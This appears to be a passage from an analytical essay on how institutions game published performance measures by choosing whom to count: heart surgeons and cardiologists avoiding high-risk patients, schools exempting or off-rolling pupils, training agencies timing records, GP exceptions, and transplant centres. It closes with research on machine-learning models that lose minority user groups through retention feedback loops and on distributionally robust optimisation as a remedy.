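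Peterson and colleagues also found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally, and that bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common. Research by Edward Hannan, who helped to build the state's registry, also seems to contradict the idea that surgeons were avoiding risk. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of New York bypass patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 7.5% grew by 73%, while the number of low-risk patients grew by 11%. Hospitals may have recorded more risk factors once doing so improved their adjusted scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of Peterson's New York patients who were over 80 rose from 7% to 11% between 1987 and 1992, and a hospital can't easily exaggerate a patient's age.

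These findings and those of Dranove and colleagues could both be true. New York's surgeons could have operated on more old and high-risk people than before, but on fewer than they would have if the state had published nothing. Only a comparison with other states can provide evidence about the latter. Such comparisons also make the fall in deaths less impressive. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, cite a study by William Ghali and colleagues which found that bypass deaths in Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time, fell about as fast as New York's between 1990 and 1992.

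When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding surgeons who would. The surgeons were responding to the report card, yet 87% of the cardiologists said it had little or no influence on where they referred people.

In a New York survey by Burack and colleagues, 67% of surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of their ratings. They were more willing to operate on equally risky patients with a torn aorta, whose deaths the state did not publish. This comparison is stronger evidence than the general complaints because the risk is the same and only the reporting of deaths differs. But surgeons who dislike report cards have a reason to emphasise the harm, and other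 surgeons may have operated on the patients they refused.

People who were not especially ill may also have lost access. Rachel Werner and colleagues compared New York with other states and found that after the report cards, the gap in bypass use between white and black patients widened by 2 percentage points, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points. Surgeons may have used race as a rough sign of risks they could not measure. If so, some patients lost the chance of surgery because of their group, regardless of their own risk.

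### Angioplasty after a heart attack

Shahian and colleagues find that the evidence of doctors avoiding high-risk patients is much stronger for angioplasty than for bypass surgery. Angioplasty patients range from people having planned, very low-risk procedures to people whose hearts have just stopped. According to *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024), deaths after the procedure rarely result from complications and mostly reflect how ill the patients already were. A cardiologist can therefore change the death rate more by choosing patients than by working more carefully.

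Joynt and colleagues compared Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 2002 and 2010 in three states that published angioplasty deaths (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) with those in seven states that did not. By 2010, the odds of having an angioplasty (the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one) were 18% lower in the states that published. They were 27% lower for patients with the most serious kind of heart attack, and 21% lower for patients whose hearts had stopped or who were in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to sustain the body.

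Differences between states may have causes other than report cards, so Joynt and colleagues also looked at Massachusetts before and after it began publishing. The odds fell from about the same as in the comparison states to 19% below them. Shahian and colleagues call this fall significant, but the margin of error they give runs from 53% lower to 38% higher, which includes the possibility of no effect.

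Overall death rates after a heart attack were similar in the two groups of states. Many of the missing procedures may have done little good, or some patients may have died for lack of treatment while better care saved about as many others.

Waldo and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they compared New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with six other north-eastern states from 2005 to 2011. The odds of having an angioplasty were again 19% lower in the states that published. The odds of dying in hospital differed as follows.

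| Heart-attack patients | Odds of dying in hospital, reporting states against the others |
|---|---|
| Those who had an angioplasty | 29% lower |
| Those who did not | 30% higher |
| Everyone | 21% higher |

Shahian and colleagues treat the 30% as a compelling sign of harm. But if doctors withhold treatment from very ill people, the treated group becomes healthier and the untreated group sicker, so the death rate can fall in the first and rise in the second even if the treatment makes no difference to anyone. Only the death rate for both groups combined avoids this problem. That rate does suggest harm, but the evidence compares different states at one time, without the before-and-after test that Dranove and colleagues used.

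Public reporting looks much better in an analysis restricted to treated patients. Cavender and colleagues examined 1.3 million angioplasties from 2009 to 2011 and found that the odds of death were 20% lower in the three reporting states than elsewhere, although predicted risk was almost the same. They acknowledge that their data exclude patients whom cardiologists declined to treat.

McCabe and colleagues come closest to direct evidence that hospitals act on this incentive. Massachusetts identified four busy angioplasty programmes as having unusually high death rates. The predicted risk of those programmes' patients then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals, after allowing for the general trend. The change was clearest among patients in less urgent condition. Cardiologists have more discretion over these cases, so this is the pattern one would expect if they were choosing their patients.

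A more recent survey suggests that cardiologists still make these choices. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) describes a questionnaire sent to 456 cardiologists who perform angioplasty in New York and Massachusetts. Of the 149 who replied, 65% said they had avoided a medically justified procedure at least twice because of concern about public reporting, and 59% said colleagues sometimes or often pressed them to avoid one because the patient might die. Two thirds did not reply, and cardiologists with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The study's funder, Abiomed, makes heart pumps for high-risk patients and so has a commercial interest in their treatment. Still, even if no one who didn't reply had ever avoided a procedure for this reason, about a fifth of the 456 would have done so at least twice.

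### The case for report cards

Publishing death rates also gives hospitals a reason to improve care, so falling rates are not always a sign that hospitals are selecting patients. In north-west England, Bridgewater and colleagues followed 25,730 bypass patients from 1997 to 2005, as hospitals' and surgeons' results became public. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8% while the predicted rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. In California, the predicted rate stayed at about 3.1% between 2003 and 2006, and the actual rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that meta-analyses find mostly positive effects on outcomes, though the studies they pool differ so much that the results are hard to interpret.

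Cutler and colleagues studied New York hospitals that the state had publicly identified as having high death rates between 1991 and 1999. In the year after being identified, these hospitals lost about five bypass patients a month, or a tenth of the average hospital's caseload. The losses were all among low-risk patients, whereas hospitals that were turning away difficult cases should have lost high-risk ones. The low-risk patients or their doctors had probably chosen other hospitals. Losing them would have raised the hospitals' raw death rates, but their risk-adjusted rates fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an earlier average of 3.8%.

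This is good evidence that the worst hospitals did more than select patients. The fall probably overstates their improvement, since a hospital that was labeled partly because of bad luck will tend to do better afterwards anyway. Cutler and colleagues had data only from New York, so they could not tell whether the missing patients had surgery at another hospital or no surgery at all.

A refusal can help the patient if it sends her to a better surgeon. The woman in the example would benefit if a more experienced surgeon could reduce her risk from 20% to 15%. Glance and colleagues found a slight tendency for higher-risk bypass patients in New York to have surgeons with better results. Dranove and colleagues found a similar shift among heart-attack patients, whose average severity rose markedly at teaching hospitals in the report-card states but not at other hospitals. In the New York survey,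 surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year were the most likely to refuse patients. This kind of matching changes which patients each hospital treats, but it need not leave anyone untreated if those who are refused find another surgeon in time.

Other refusals spare patients an operation that would not help them. If a patient's risk of dying is 60% with or without surgery, refusing to operate keeps the surgeon's expected death rate from rising to about 2.6% and saves the patient and the family a futile ordeal. Shahian and colleagues count this among the possible benefits of report cards. But refusing the woman who would gain 30 points also keeps the surgeon's death rate down, so the rate doesn't help the surgeon tell the two patients apart.

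### Separating improvement from selection

A falling death rate among treated patients fits all of these explanations. They differ in what happens to everyone who has the disease.

| What changes | Death rate among treated patients | Death rate among everyone with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons provide better care | Falls | Falls |
| Surgeons refuse patients who would benefit | Falls | Rises |
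| Surgeons stop performing futile operations | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Sicker patients move to better surgeons | Falls overall, but may rise at the best hospitals | Falls |

The last column is informative only when compared with places that don't publish death rates, because survival was improving in most places anyway. It also combines the effects of changes that happen together. If a hospital saved ten lives through better care and lost ten by refusing people, the total would not change. To count the lives lost through refusals, a researcher would have to follow the patients whom doctors declined, find out whether anyone else treated them, and estimate from trials or close comparisons what treatment would have done for them. The measure of illness should also come from records that the graded hospital doesn't write.

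By this standard, the studies of Dranove, Joynt and Waldo carry more weight than the larger number that count only treated patients. Two of the three suggest harm, but they don't show that hospitals failed to improve. Hospitals most likely both improved their care and avoided high-risk patients, and much of the harm probably fell on patients who went untreated and so weren't counted in the published death rates.

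### Report cards in 2025 and 2026

Public reporting continues despite these arguments. University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* describes New York's reports on hospitals and individual doctors as annual, though they appear late. In April 2023, for example, the hospital group Northwell was still publicising results for patients discharged in 2017 to 2019. California's Department of Health Care Access and Information has published figures for 2024. Its *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft* rates every state-licensed hospital that performs the operation, and its *Elective Percutaneous Coronary Intervention (PCI) Program Report, 2024* covers deaths and strokes after angioplasty.

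The Society of Thoracic Surgeons runs a voluntary national scheme that awards hospitals up to three stars. The latest ratings used data from 941 participants in the United States and Canada, for operations between July 2022 and June 2025, according to a press release by Allegheny Health Network (2026). The stars combine deaths with complications such as stroke and kidney failure, so a single death matters less than it does in a table of death rates. A surgeon can still improve most of these measures by choosing healthier patients.

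Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) report in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that the United Kingdom remains one of the few countries to publish death rates for named heart surgeons. They credit public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes but warn that it can lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies they reviewed, so their review does more to show that disagreement over public reporting continues than to resolve it.

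According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*, the state's reports on individual cardiologists, starting with the one on 2018 to 2021, leave out patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the 24 hours before percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), as well as some patients in shock. The change followed concerns that doctors were avoiding such patients. Hospital-level reports still include them, so a cardiologist who accepts one of these patients no longer risks a worse personal rating but may still lower the hospital's.

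## Schools, training programmes, family doctors and transplant centres

Unlike a surgeon, who can decline a patient, a state school can't turn away most pupils, but it has some say over whose test results count. In the 1990s several American states and cities began to grade schools on test scores. The rules left out some pupils, such as those with severe disabilities, so that schools would not be marked down for teaching them. These exemptions also let a school raise its results without improving its teaching.

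### Pupils whose scores don't count

From 1993, Texas rated its schools mainly on the share of pupils who passed state tests. Schools in the lowest category risked sanctions, and those in the highest escaped some regulations. The pass rate excluded pupils who were absent, in special education, taking a Spanish-language test or new to the district. Suppose 48 of a school's 100 pupils would pass, and the school needs a pass rate above 50%. If it exempts five pupils who would fail, its pass rate rises to 48 out of 95, or 50.5%.

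White, Hispanic, black and economically disadvantaged pupils each had to reach the required pass rate separately. A group that was likely to fall short could hold back the whole school, so the school had more reason to exempt pupils in that group than other pupils. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, tested whether schools did this. They compared groups within the same school and year, using 11,026 annual observations of schools from 1995 to 1998. In their most demanding comparison, the exemption rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 points higher for black pupils when those groups were holding the school back, increases of roughly 7% and 14% on the usual rates. They found no such effect for white pupils.

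The separate targets were meant to make schools attend to every group. But they also used averages over fewer pupils, so each exemption made more difference. A group with fewer than 30 tested pupils didn't affect the rating, so a school with exactly 30 in a group could remove that group from its rating by exempting one child.

Cullen and Reback describe the gaming as moderate. Strong incentives made a school 11% more likely to increase its share of exempt pupils from one year to the next. Across Texas, the total share of exempt pupils fell after 1995, mainly because fewer pupils counted as new arrivals, a category that the state tightened in 1997. They also cite Hanushek and Raymond's comparison of states, which found no relationship between strong accountability policies and special-education rates.

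In the mid-1990s Chicago began to judge elementary schools on their reading results and to put weak ones on probation. The scores of many pupils in special education did not count. The economist Brian Jacob found that by 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points, a relative increase of 14% to 24%. Among low-scoring sixth-graders, placements rose by about 50% at the weakest schools and 32% at middling ones, but not at the strongest, which were at little risk of probation.

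Chicago's test scores also rose substantially. Schools were changing which pupils counted, but this seems to explain only a little of the rise. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob reports similar results when he includes every pupil who took the test, whether or not the score counted. He attributes much of the improvement to practice in the particular skills tested and to greater effort during the exam.

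Schools can also keep a pupil away on the day of the test by suspending them. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), David Figlio examined 41,803 incidents of misbehaviour at 504 Florida schools over four years. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils. Comparing pupils from the same incident avoids the problem that low achievers may commit different offences. On average, schools suspended the lower achievers for 2.35 days and the higher achievers for 1.91.

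The difference grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in the grades whose results had consequences for the school. The pupils' previous behaviour could explain the difference itself, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern. Jay Greene, another researcher who had studied Florida's tests, accepted the finding but considered the effects relatively small.

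A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that keeping low achievers away no longer helped schools, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. This protects a pupil who starts with low marks but is likely to improve. But, like a surgeon graded on average benefit, a school could still do better by excluding the pupils likely to improve least.

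### Closing one exemption and opening another

In 1999, Texas began to count the test scores of special-education pupils. Choi followed Texas public-school pupils through education and employment records from 1994 to 2019, and found that schools responded by exempting more special-education pupils from the tests, especially those with low previous scores. The change led to fewer high-school graduations and less employment in adulthood, so exemptions harmed some of the pupils whom schools no longer had to count.

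Pupils can also be left out of the average because they never reach the tested grade. Texas tested the tenth grade but not the ninth. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, linked rising tenth-grade scores to sharp increases in the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school. The timing is suggestive, but Cullen and Reback note that a similar earlier finding, on minority pupils who repeated grades, weakened when other researchers showed that the trend had begun before the ratings.

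### Leaving before the exam year ends

In England, when pupils are counted matters more than exemptions. Pupils usually take their GCSE exams at 16, at the end of Year 11, and the government publishes each school's results. For the 2026 results, the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data* (2026) counts pupils who were on a state school's roll in Year 11 on 15 January 2026. A pupil who left in December does not count towards the school's results, even after more than four years there. Removing pupils without formally excluding them, when this mainly benefits the school, is called "off-rolling".

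FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses official school records, followed 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7 in January 2020. By the end of Year 11, 46,000 had left mainstream state schools. The researchers could find a destination for 22,000 of them but not for the other 24,000, some of whom will have emigrated. Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to change schools or leave the mainstream sector.

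The true amount of off-rolling could be lower or higher than these figures. Many pupils leave because their families move or choose to educate them at home. But FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two* (2019) points out that a school can also off-roll a pupil to another state school, so that the pupil never leaves the system.

The Education Policy Institute's *Unexplained pupil exits*, which a teachers' union sponsored, tried to exclude moves with a family reason, such as a change of address. Of the pupils due to finish school in 2017, 49,100, or 8.1%, had at least one move that the researchers could not explain. About 6% of schools accounted for 23% of these exits. This is a reason to investigate those schools, but it could also happen if they serve pupils with less settled lives. The institute's later estimates range from more than 60,000 pupils, reported by Tes, to 34,000, reported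 in Schools Week's *Managed moves track outcomes and involve independent representative councils told*. The lower figure covers only moves between schools. Because the estimates cover different kinds of move, they don't show a trend.

The pandemic provided a rough test of how much published results matter. The government cancelled exams in 2021 and published no school results for that year's pupils. FFT Education Datalab's *How many pupils leave schools between Year 7 and Year 11* (2024) found that 6.6% of them had left mainstream state schools by the spring of Year 11, compared with about 7% of those finishing in 2019 and 2023, a difference of roughly 2,000 pupils. Lockdown may have caused this difference by keeping families from moving. But the effect of publication could also be larger than the difference suggests, because schools had expected results to be published for most of those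 pupils' five years.

English rules became stricter in 2026. In its schools white paper, the government promised to track pupil movements on an internal dashboard and review them every year, according to Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed, but warnings over ‘gaps in data’*. Jon Andrews of the Education Policy Institute supported the plan but said that a dashboard could not show whether a particular move was good for the child. Schools still don't have to report why a pupil left unless they permanently excluded that pupil. New official guidance gives examples of off-rolling, including transfers to alternative provision against the pupil's interests, according to Schools Week's *Don’t prioritise managed moves over waiting list pupils, schools told*.

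### Choosing when a trainee has finished

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which governed federal training for poor and unemployed Americans until 2000, training agencies could earn bonuses that depended partly on how many trainees had jobs when they officially left the programme. Agencies had some choice over when this employment was measured, because they decided when to record each departure and could wait up to 90 days after training ended.

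Suppose 100 people complete their training and 60 have jobs on the last day. Over the next 90 days, 12 of the other 40 find work, but 8 of the original 60 lose their jobs. Recording everybody on the last day gives an employment rate of 60%, and recording everybody on day 90 gives 64%. If the agency instead records the 60 on the last day and each of the others on the day they find work or on day 90, whichever comes first, the rate is 72%, even though the training is the same.

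An agency can also move an unemployed trainee into the next year's average by keeping them enrolled until that year starts. An agency just short of its annual target has a reason to do this, but one that has easily passed the target, or has no chance of reaching it, loses nothing by recording the trainee now.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies reported strategically. They also asked whether this was only an accounting trick or took staff time and other resources away from useful work, and concluded that it had damaged the programme's true goal.

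The same bonuses gave caseworkers a reason to accept applicants who would probably find jobs anyway, a practice economists call cream-skimming. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to favour applicants with poor prospects, even though this could reduce the centre's measured success. They attribute this preference to the caseworkers' wish to help those most in need.

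The evidence comes from only one centre, but it shows that staff can have an incentive to select and still do the opposite. The two findings about training are compatible. Turning away someone who badly needs help conflicts with the reasons many people become caseworkers, but holding back a form for a few weeks probably doesn't feel harmful.

### Excepting patients from a target

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began to pay general practices according to the share of eligible patients who received particular treatments or reached particular targets, such as a blood-pressure limit for people with diabetes. The rules let practices exclude, or "except", patients from the calculation if they refused treatment, ignored repeated invitations or were too frail to benefit. Without these exceptions, the payments might have encouraged doctors to press drugs on dying patients.

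In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008), Doran and colleagues examined computer records from 8,105 practices, 96% of those in England, for the year to March 2006. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients from the targets, and the middle half excluded between 4.0% and 6.9%. Characteristics of patients and practices explained only 2.7% of the variation in exclusion rates. Exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. They found little evidence of widespread gaming.

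The rates are modest, but even a few exceptions can increase the payment to a practice near a target. If 70 of 100 patients reach the required blood pressure and full payment requires 75%, excluding seven of the other 30 as exceptions raises the rate to 75.3%. Practices made more exceptions for treatments and health outcomes than for routine checks. This could be gaming, because those targets are harder to meet, or good medicine, because a drug is more likely than a blood-pressure reading to be unsuitable for a patient.

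*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) looked at how exceptions varied between practices and within the same practice over time, and at how many patients each practice reported as having a disease. The patterns suggested that practices were changing who was counted in the denominator as well as working on patients' care. This doesn't contradict Doran and colleagues, because a practice can make few exceptions overall and still make some of them for the money.

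Diagnosing more patients also changes the denominator. Suppose the practice with 100 diabetic patients tests more people and finds 20 with mild diabetes, of whom 18 already meet the blood-pressure target. Its success rate rises from 70% to 73.3%, although none of the original patients is healthier. This is not necessarily gaming, because the newly diagnosed patients may well benefit from earlier treatment, but the practice's rate would rise before they had received any.

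### The Will Rogers phenomenon

The newly diagnosed patients also leave the group without diabetes. If they were less healthy than the average member of that group, its average health rises as well. Reclassifying them can therefore improve both groups' averages without improving anyone's outcome.

The same thing can happen when a pupil changes schools. Suppose the pupil with a mark of 60 moves from school A to school B and would get the same mark at either.

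| | Marks before | Mean before | Marks after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 80, 70, 60 | 70 | 80, 70 | 75 |
| School B | 50, 40, 30 | 40 | 60, 50, 40, 30 | 45 |
| Both schools | All six | 55 | All six | 55 |

Both schools' averages rise whenever a pupil who scores below school A's average but above school B's moves from A to B. The average for all six pupils stays at 55 because more of them now attend the lower-scoring school.

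Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) named this effect in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, after a joke attributed to the American humorist that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states. They found that lung-cancer patients treated in 1977 survived longer than earlier patients at every stage of the disease. Newer scans were finding small spreads of cancer that doctors would previously have missed, so doctors now assigned some patients to a later stage. These patients were sicker than most early-stage patients but healthier than most late-stage patients, so average survival rose in both groups.

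Better treatment would also have raised survival at each stage, so the stage-by-stage figures were consistent with both explanations. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped patients by their symptoms, which the new scans did not affect, the apparent improvement largely disappeared. A school system could produce a similar illusion by moving its weakest mainstream pupils into special education, if averages rose in both kinds of class while the pupils as a whole did no better.

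### Transplant survival and the number of transplants

Transplant hospitals can affect both the people who receive an organ and those who are waiting for one. From 2007, an American programme risked losing Medicare's approval if too many recipients died, or too many transplanted organs failed, within a year of the transplant. Statisticians calculated how many deaths or failures to expect, given the condition of the donors and recipients. A programme fell below the standard if its actual number exceeded the expected one by more than three and by more than 50%, and if chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

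This measure excluded patients who died while waiting for a transplant. A hospital could therefore protect its survival rate by declining a doubtful organ or removing a very ill patient from its list. As with heart surgery, doctors might not trust risk adjustment to remove this incentive.

*The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States* (Schold et al., 2013) compared 46 kidney centres that received poor evaluations with 157 that did not. Afterwards, the poorly rated centres performed an average of 22.4 fewer transplants, while the others performed 7.8 more. The poorly rated centres also made less use of kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage. Some of the decline probably had another cause, since these centres also lost privately insured patients, whose insurers may have sent them elsewhere.

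Hospitals decline many organs. Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes in Kidney Transplant Candidates*, followed about 280,000 people who had received at least one offer between 2008 and 2015. Those who died or left the list without a transplant had received a median of 16 offers. Hospitals attributed more than nine in ten refusals to concerns about the organ or donor. Many patients therefore died after a hospital had refused a kidney for them, but we can't tell from these data how many refusals were due to the survival standard.

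The evidence on waiting lists bears more directly on the standard itself. Dolgin and colleagues (2016), in *Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, found that hospitals removed more liver patients as too sick for surgery after the 2007 rules took effect, without a matching improvement in survival after transplant. However, liver care changed in other ways over the same years, and some patients do become too ill to benefit from a transplant.

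In September 2019 the federal government stopped requiring existing transplant programmes to meet the one-year survival standard to keep Medicare's approval. It was concerned that the standard had led hospitals to avoid some patients and let usable organs go to waste. If the standard had been the main reason hospitals turned down kidneys, they should have accepted a larger share of the available kidneys after the change.

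Transplant centres accepted a smaller share of kidneys from deceased donors. About a fifth of the kidneys recovered from these donors went unused in 2019, and more than a quarter in 2022, according to national transplant figures. Kidney transplants rose from about 23,400 in 2019 to about 27,800 in 2024, but the number of deceased donors grew faster, from about 11,900 to about 17,000. The increase in transplants seems to have come from more donors rather than greater willingness to use each kidney.

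This is weak evidence that the old standard had done no harm. The additional donors were often older or had died in circumstances that make their kidneys riskier to use, and a new system for distributing kidneys began in 2021. Insurers and the national transplant network also kept examining survival rates. The 2019 change removed one penalty based on an average, but it didn't pay hospitals for performing more transplants.

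Medicare began to do that in July 2025 with the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, a compulsory six-year trial at 103 kidney transplant hospitals. Each hospital can earn 60 points for the number of transplants it performs relative to a target, 20 for accepting the organs it is offered, and 20 for the share of transplanted kidneys that keep working. Hospitals with high scores can receive up to $15,000 for each Medicare transplant, and from the second year those with low scores can owe up to $2,000. Medicare chose the participating regions at random, so comparing them with the other regions should eventually give much better evidence than data from the years after 2019. The trial's first year ended only in June 2026.

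Suppose a hospital whose recipients have a 95% chance of keeping a working kidney for a year considers a patient whose chance is 85%. Under the old standard, the hospital had a reason to hesitate if it doubted the risk adjustment. Under the new model, the transplant adds to the count straight away and only slightly lowers the smaller quality score. But a transplant that adds ten years to someone's life counts the same as one that adds very little, and a hospital short of operating time can raise its count by choosing quick, uncomplicated cases.

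The 20 points for accepting organs still depend on an average over offers. Hospitals can set filters in the national system to block offers of kidneys they would probably refuse. This can help patients elsewhere, because a kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another declines it. Filtering also raises the hospital's acceptance rate, even if the hospital accepts no more kidneys than before.

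## How minimising average error can drive a group of users away

The staff of a hospital, school or training agency can often see how a decision about one person will affect their figures, but a machine-learning service can lose much of a group of users without anybody making such a decision, as when a speech recogniser drives away people with minority accents. A small group has little weight in the average error that engineers minimise, and its weight shrinks further each time members leave and the engineers retrain the model.

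Hashimoto and colleagues, who gave that example, turned this loop into a mathematical model that later researchers have built on. Time passes in rounds. If N is the number of users in a group and R is the group's average error, then

N next round = N × ν(R) + b

where ν(R) is the share of the group that stays, which falls as the error rises, and b is the number of newcomers. In each round the engineers fit a new model to everyone who is using the service at that point.

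In the first simulation, each of two groups starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 more each round, and the share of each group that leaves equals the model's error rate on that group. The model separates two classes of points with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, and the model starts close to it. Then chance makes one group slightly smaller, so the next line fits the larger group slightly better, and the gap grows. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from the smaller group, and the model makes many errors on it.

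"Almost none" can only describe the group's share of users, since about 1,000 of its members still arrive every round. Under this rule, a group's size is stable when it equals b divided by the group's error rate, because departures then equal arrivals. The invented figures below assume 1,000 newcomers per group each round.

| | Both groups have 10% errors | One group has 1%, the other 50% |
|---|---|---|
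| Users in the first group | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Users in the second group | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Average error among all current users | 10% | About 2% |
| Average error among newcomers | 10% | 25.5% |

In the second case the company has five times as many users and a fifth of the average error, though the typical newcomer gets much worse service. Adding up correct predictions instead of averaging them wouldn't reveal the problem, because the total rises from 18,000 to 100,000 a round.

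### Why an even split may not last

In another of Hashimoto's examples, everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has the value 1, and the model must make a single prediction for all of them. A user's error is the squared distance between the prediction and their value, and the share of users who stay is e^(−error). The prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the users' values. If the groups are the same size, the mean is 0, everyone has an error of 1, and about 37% of each group stays.

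Suppose chance raises the second group's share from 50% to 51%. The mean moves to 0.02, so the larger group's error falls to about 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.04. Each error has changed by 0.04, which is 4 times the change in the share. Hashimoto and colleagues use this multiplier to measure instability. For two equal groups, the even split fails if the multiplier exceeds

2 × (share who leave) / (rate at which retention falls as error rises) = 2 × (1 − e⁻¹) / e⁻¹ ≈ 3.4

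The threshold exists because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and pull the mix back towards even. A multiplier of 4 is too large for them to restore the balance. The larger group's share goes from 51% to about 51.1% in the next round, and the imbalance keeps growing by roughly 10% a round at first. Eventually the model predicts very nearly 1 for everybody. The larger group then has almost no error and hardly anyone leaves it, while the smaller group has an error of about 4 and loses 98% of its members each round.

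More patient users would make the even split less stable, because they would stay longer and the evenly balanced newcomers would make up a smaller part of each round's users. If the share who stay were e^(−error/2), the threshold would fall to about 2.6 and the imbalance would grow by about 21% a round.

If the model minimises absolute instead of squared error, its best prediction is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group outnumbers the other. No retention function can then keep the even split stable.

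### Protecting a group that nobody has identified

Engineers could give each group equal weight if they knew who belonged to it, but a speech service may not know which users have which accent. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method called distributionally robust optimisation, for which engineers need to specify only the minimum size of the groups to protect. For each model, the method finds the highest average error that can result from reweighting the current users within a set distance of the actual mix. It then chooses the model for which that error is lowest.

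Let α be the smallest share that a protected group may have. The permitted distance is

r = (1/α − 1)²

which is 16 if α is 20%. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in users' weights. It is large enough to include a "mix" that consists only of one protected group. That group's error therefore cannot exceed the worst-case error:

error of any protected group ≤ worst average error over all mixes within distance r

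Lowering the right-hand side lowers the limit on every protected group's error, even though the groups are unlabelled. In practice, the method ignores users whose error is below a cut-off and gives extra weight to those far above it.

This protection can raise the average error. Suppose 90% of users have the value −1 and 10% have the value 1. Minimising the average absolute error gives a prediction of about −1, while the robust method gives one close to 0. The robust method lowers the minority's error from about 2 to 1, but it raises the majority's from about 0 to 1 and the average from about 0.2 to 1.

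The protection can last across rounds, because a group with a low enough error will not shrink below the minimum share. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to check in practice. In the simulation with two groups of 1,000, ordinary training usually failed the smaller group after about 300 rounds, but the robust method kept its accuracy at about 80%. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) later proved that repeated robust training converges under certain assumptions about the objective and how the population responds.

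Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They built ten autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, training one ordinary and one robust system on each of five mixes of the two dialects. They asked 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to copy out ten tweets, rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the system. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the robust method raised its median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered the figures for Standard American English.

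These retention figures depend on what people said they would do after one short task. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect, regardless of how the worker wrote, and simulated the later rounds from the answers because a full online experiment would have cost too much. More generally, the robust method also gives extra weight to high errors that come from noise or from people who deliberately submit misleading data. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

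### When a fairness rule makes the loss worse

A company that does know its users' groups might require some form of equality between them every time it trains the model. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that this can worsen a group's decline. They used the same retention rule, but their model scores each person and can use a different cut-off for each group.

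Suppose a medical app warns users whose score is above a cut-off, and the cut-off that produces the fewest errors is 60 for group A and 40 for group B. Without a fairness rule, the app uses 60 and 40 however large the groups are. One group may still lose more people than the other, but its smaller share doesn't lead to more errors. A fairness rule that requires a single cut-off creates a feedback loop. The best cut-off is then a compromise, perhaps 50 while the groups are equal in size. As A's share grows, the compromise moves towards 60, B gets more errors, and more of B leaves, which increases A's share again.

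Requiring the app to warn the same share of each group, or to have the same rate of false alarms in each, has a similar effect. Either rule links the two cut-offs, so the best pair depends on which group is larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under any of these rules and some assumptions about the scores, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share until the mix of groups settles. A service that uses one model for everyone is in effect following the single cut-off rule.

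They recommend equalising the groups' error rates when errors are what make people leave. Both groups then lose members at the same rate, and each group's share of users settles at its share of newcomers. But in this model, separate cut-offs already give each group as few errors as possible, so the company can equalise the rates only by making more errors on the better-served group. The other group keeps its share because more people leave the better-served one. If people leave for another reason, such as being rejected by a lender, equal error rates may not even preserve the shares.

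Zhang and colleagues tested their results on artificial data and on a standard set of income records. The records contain no information about people leaving a service, so the researchers had to supply the retention rule themselves.

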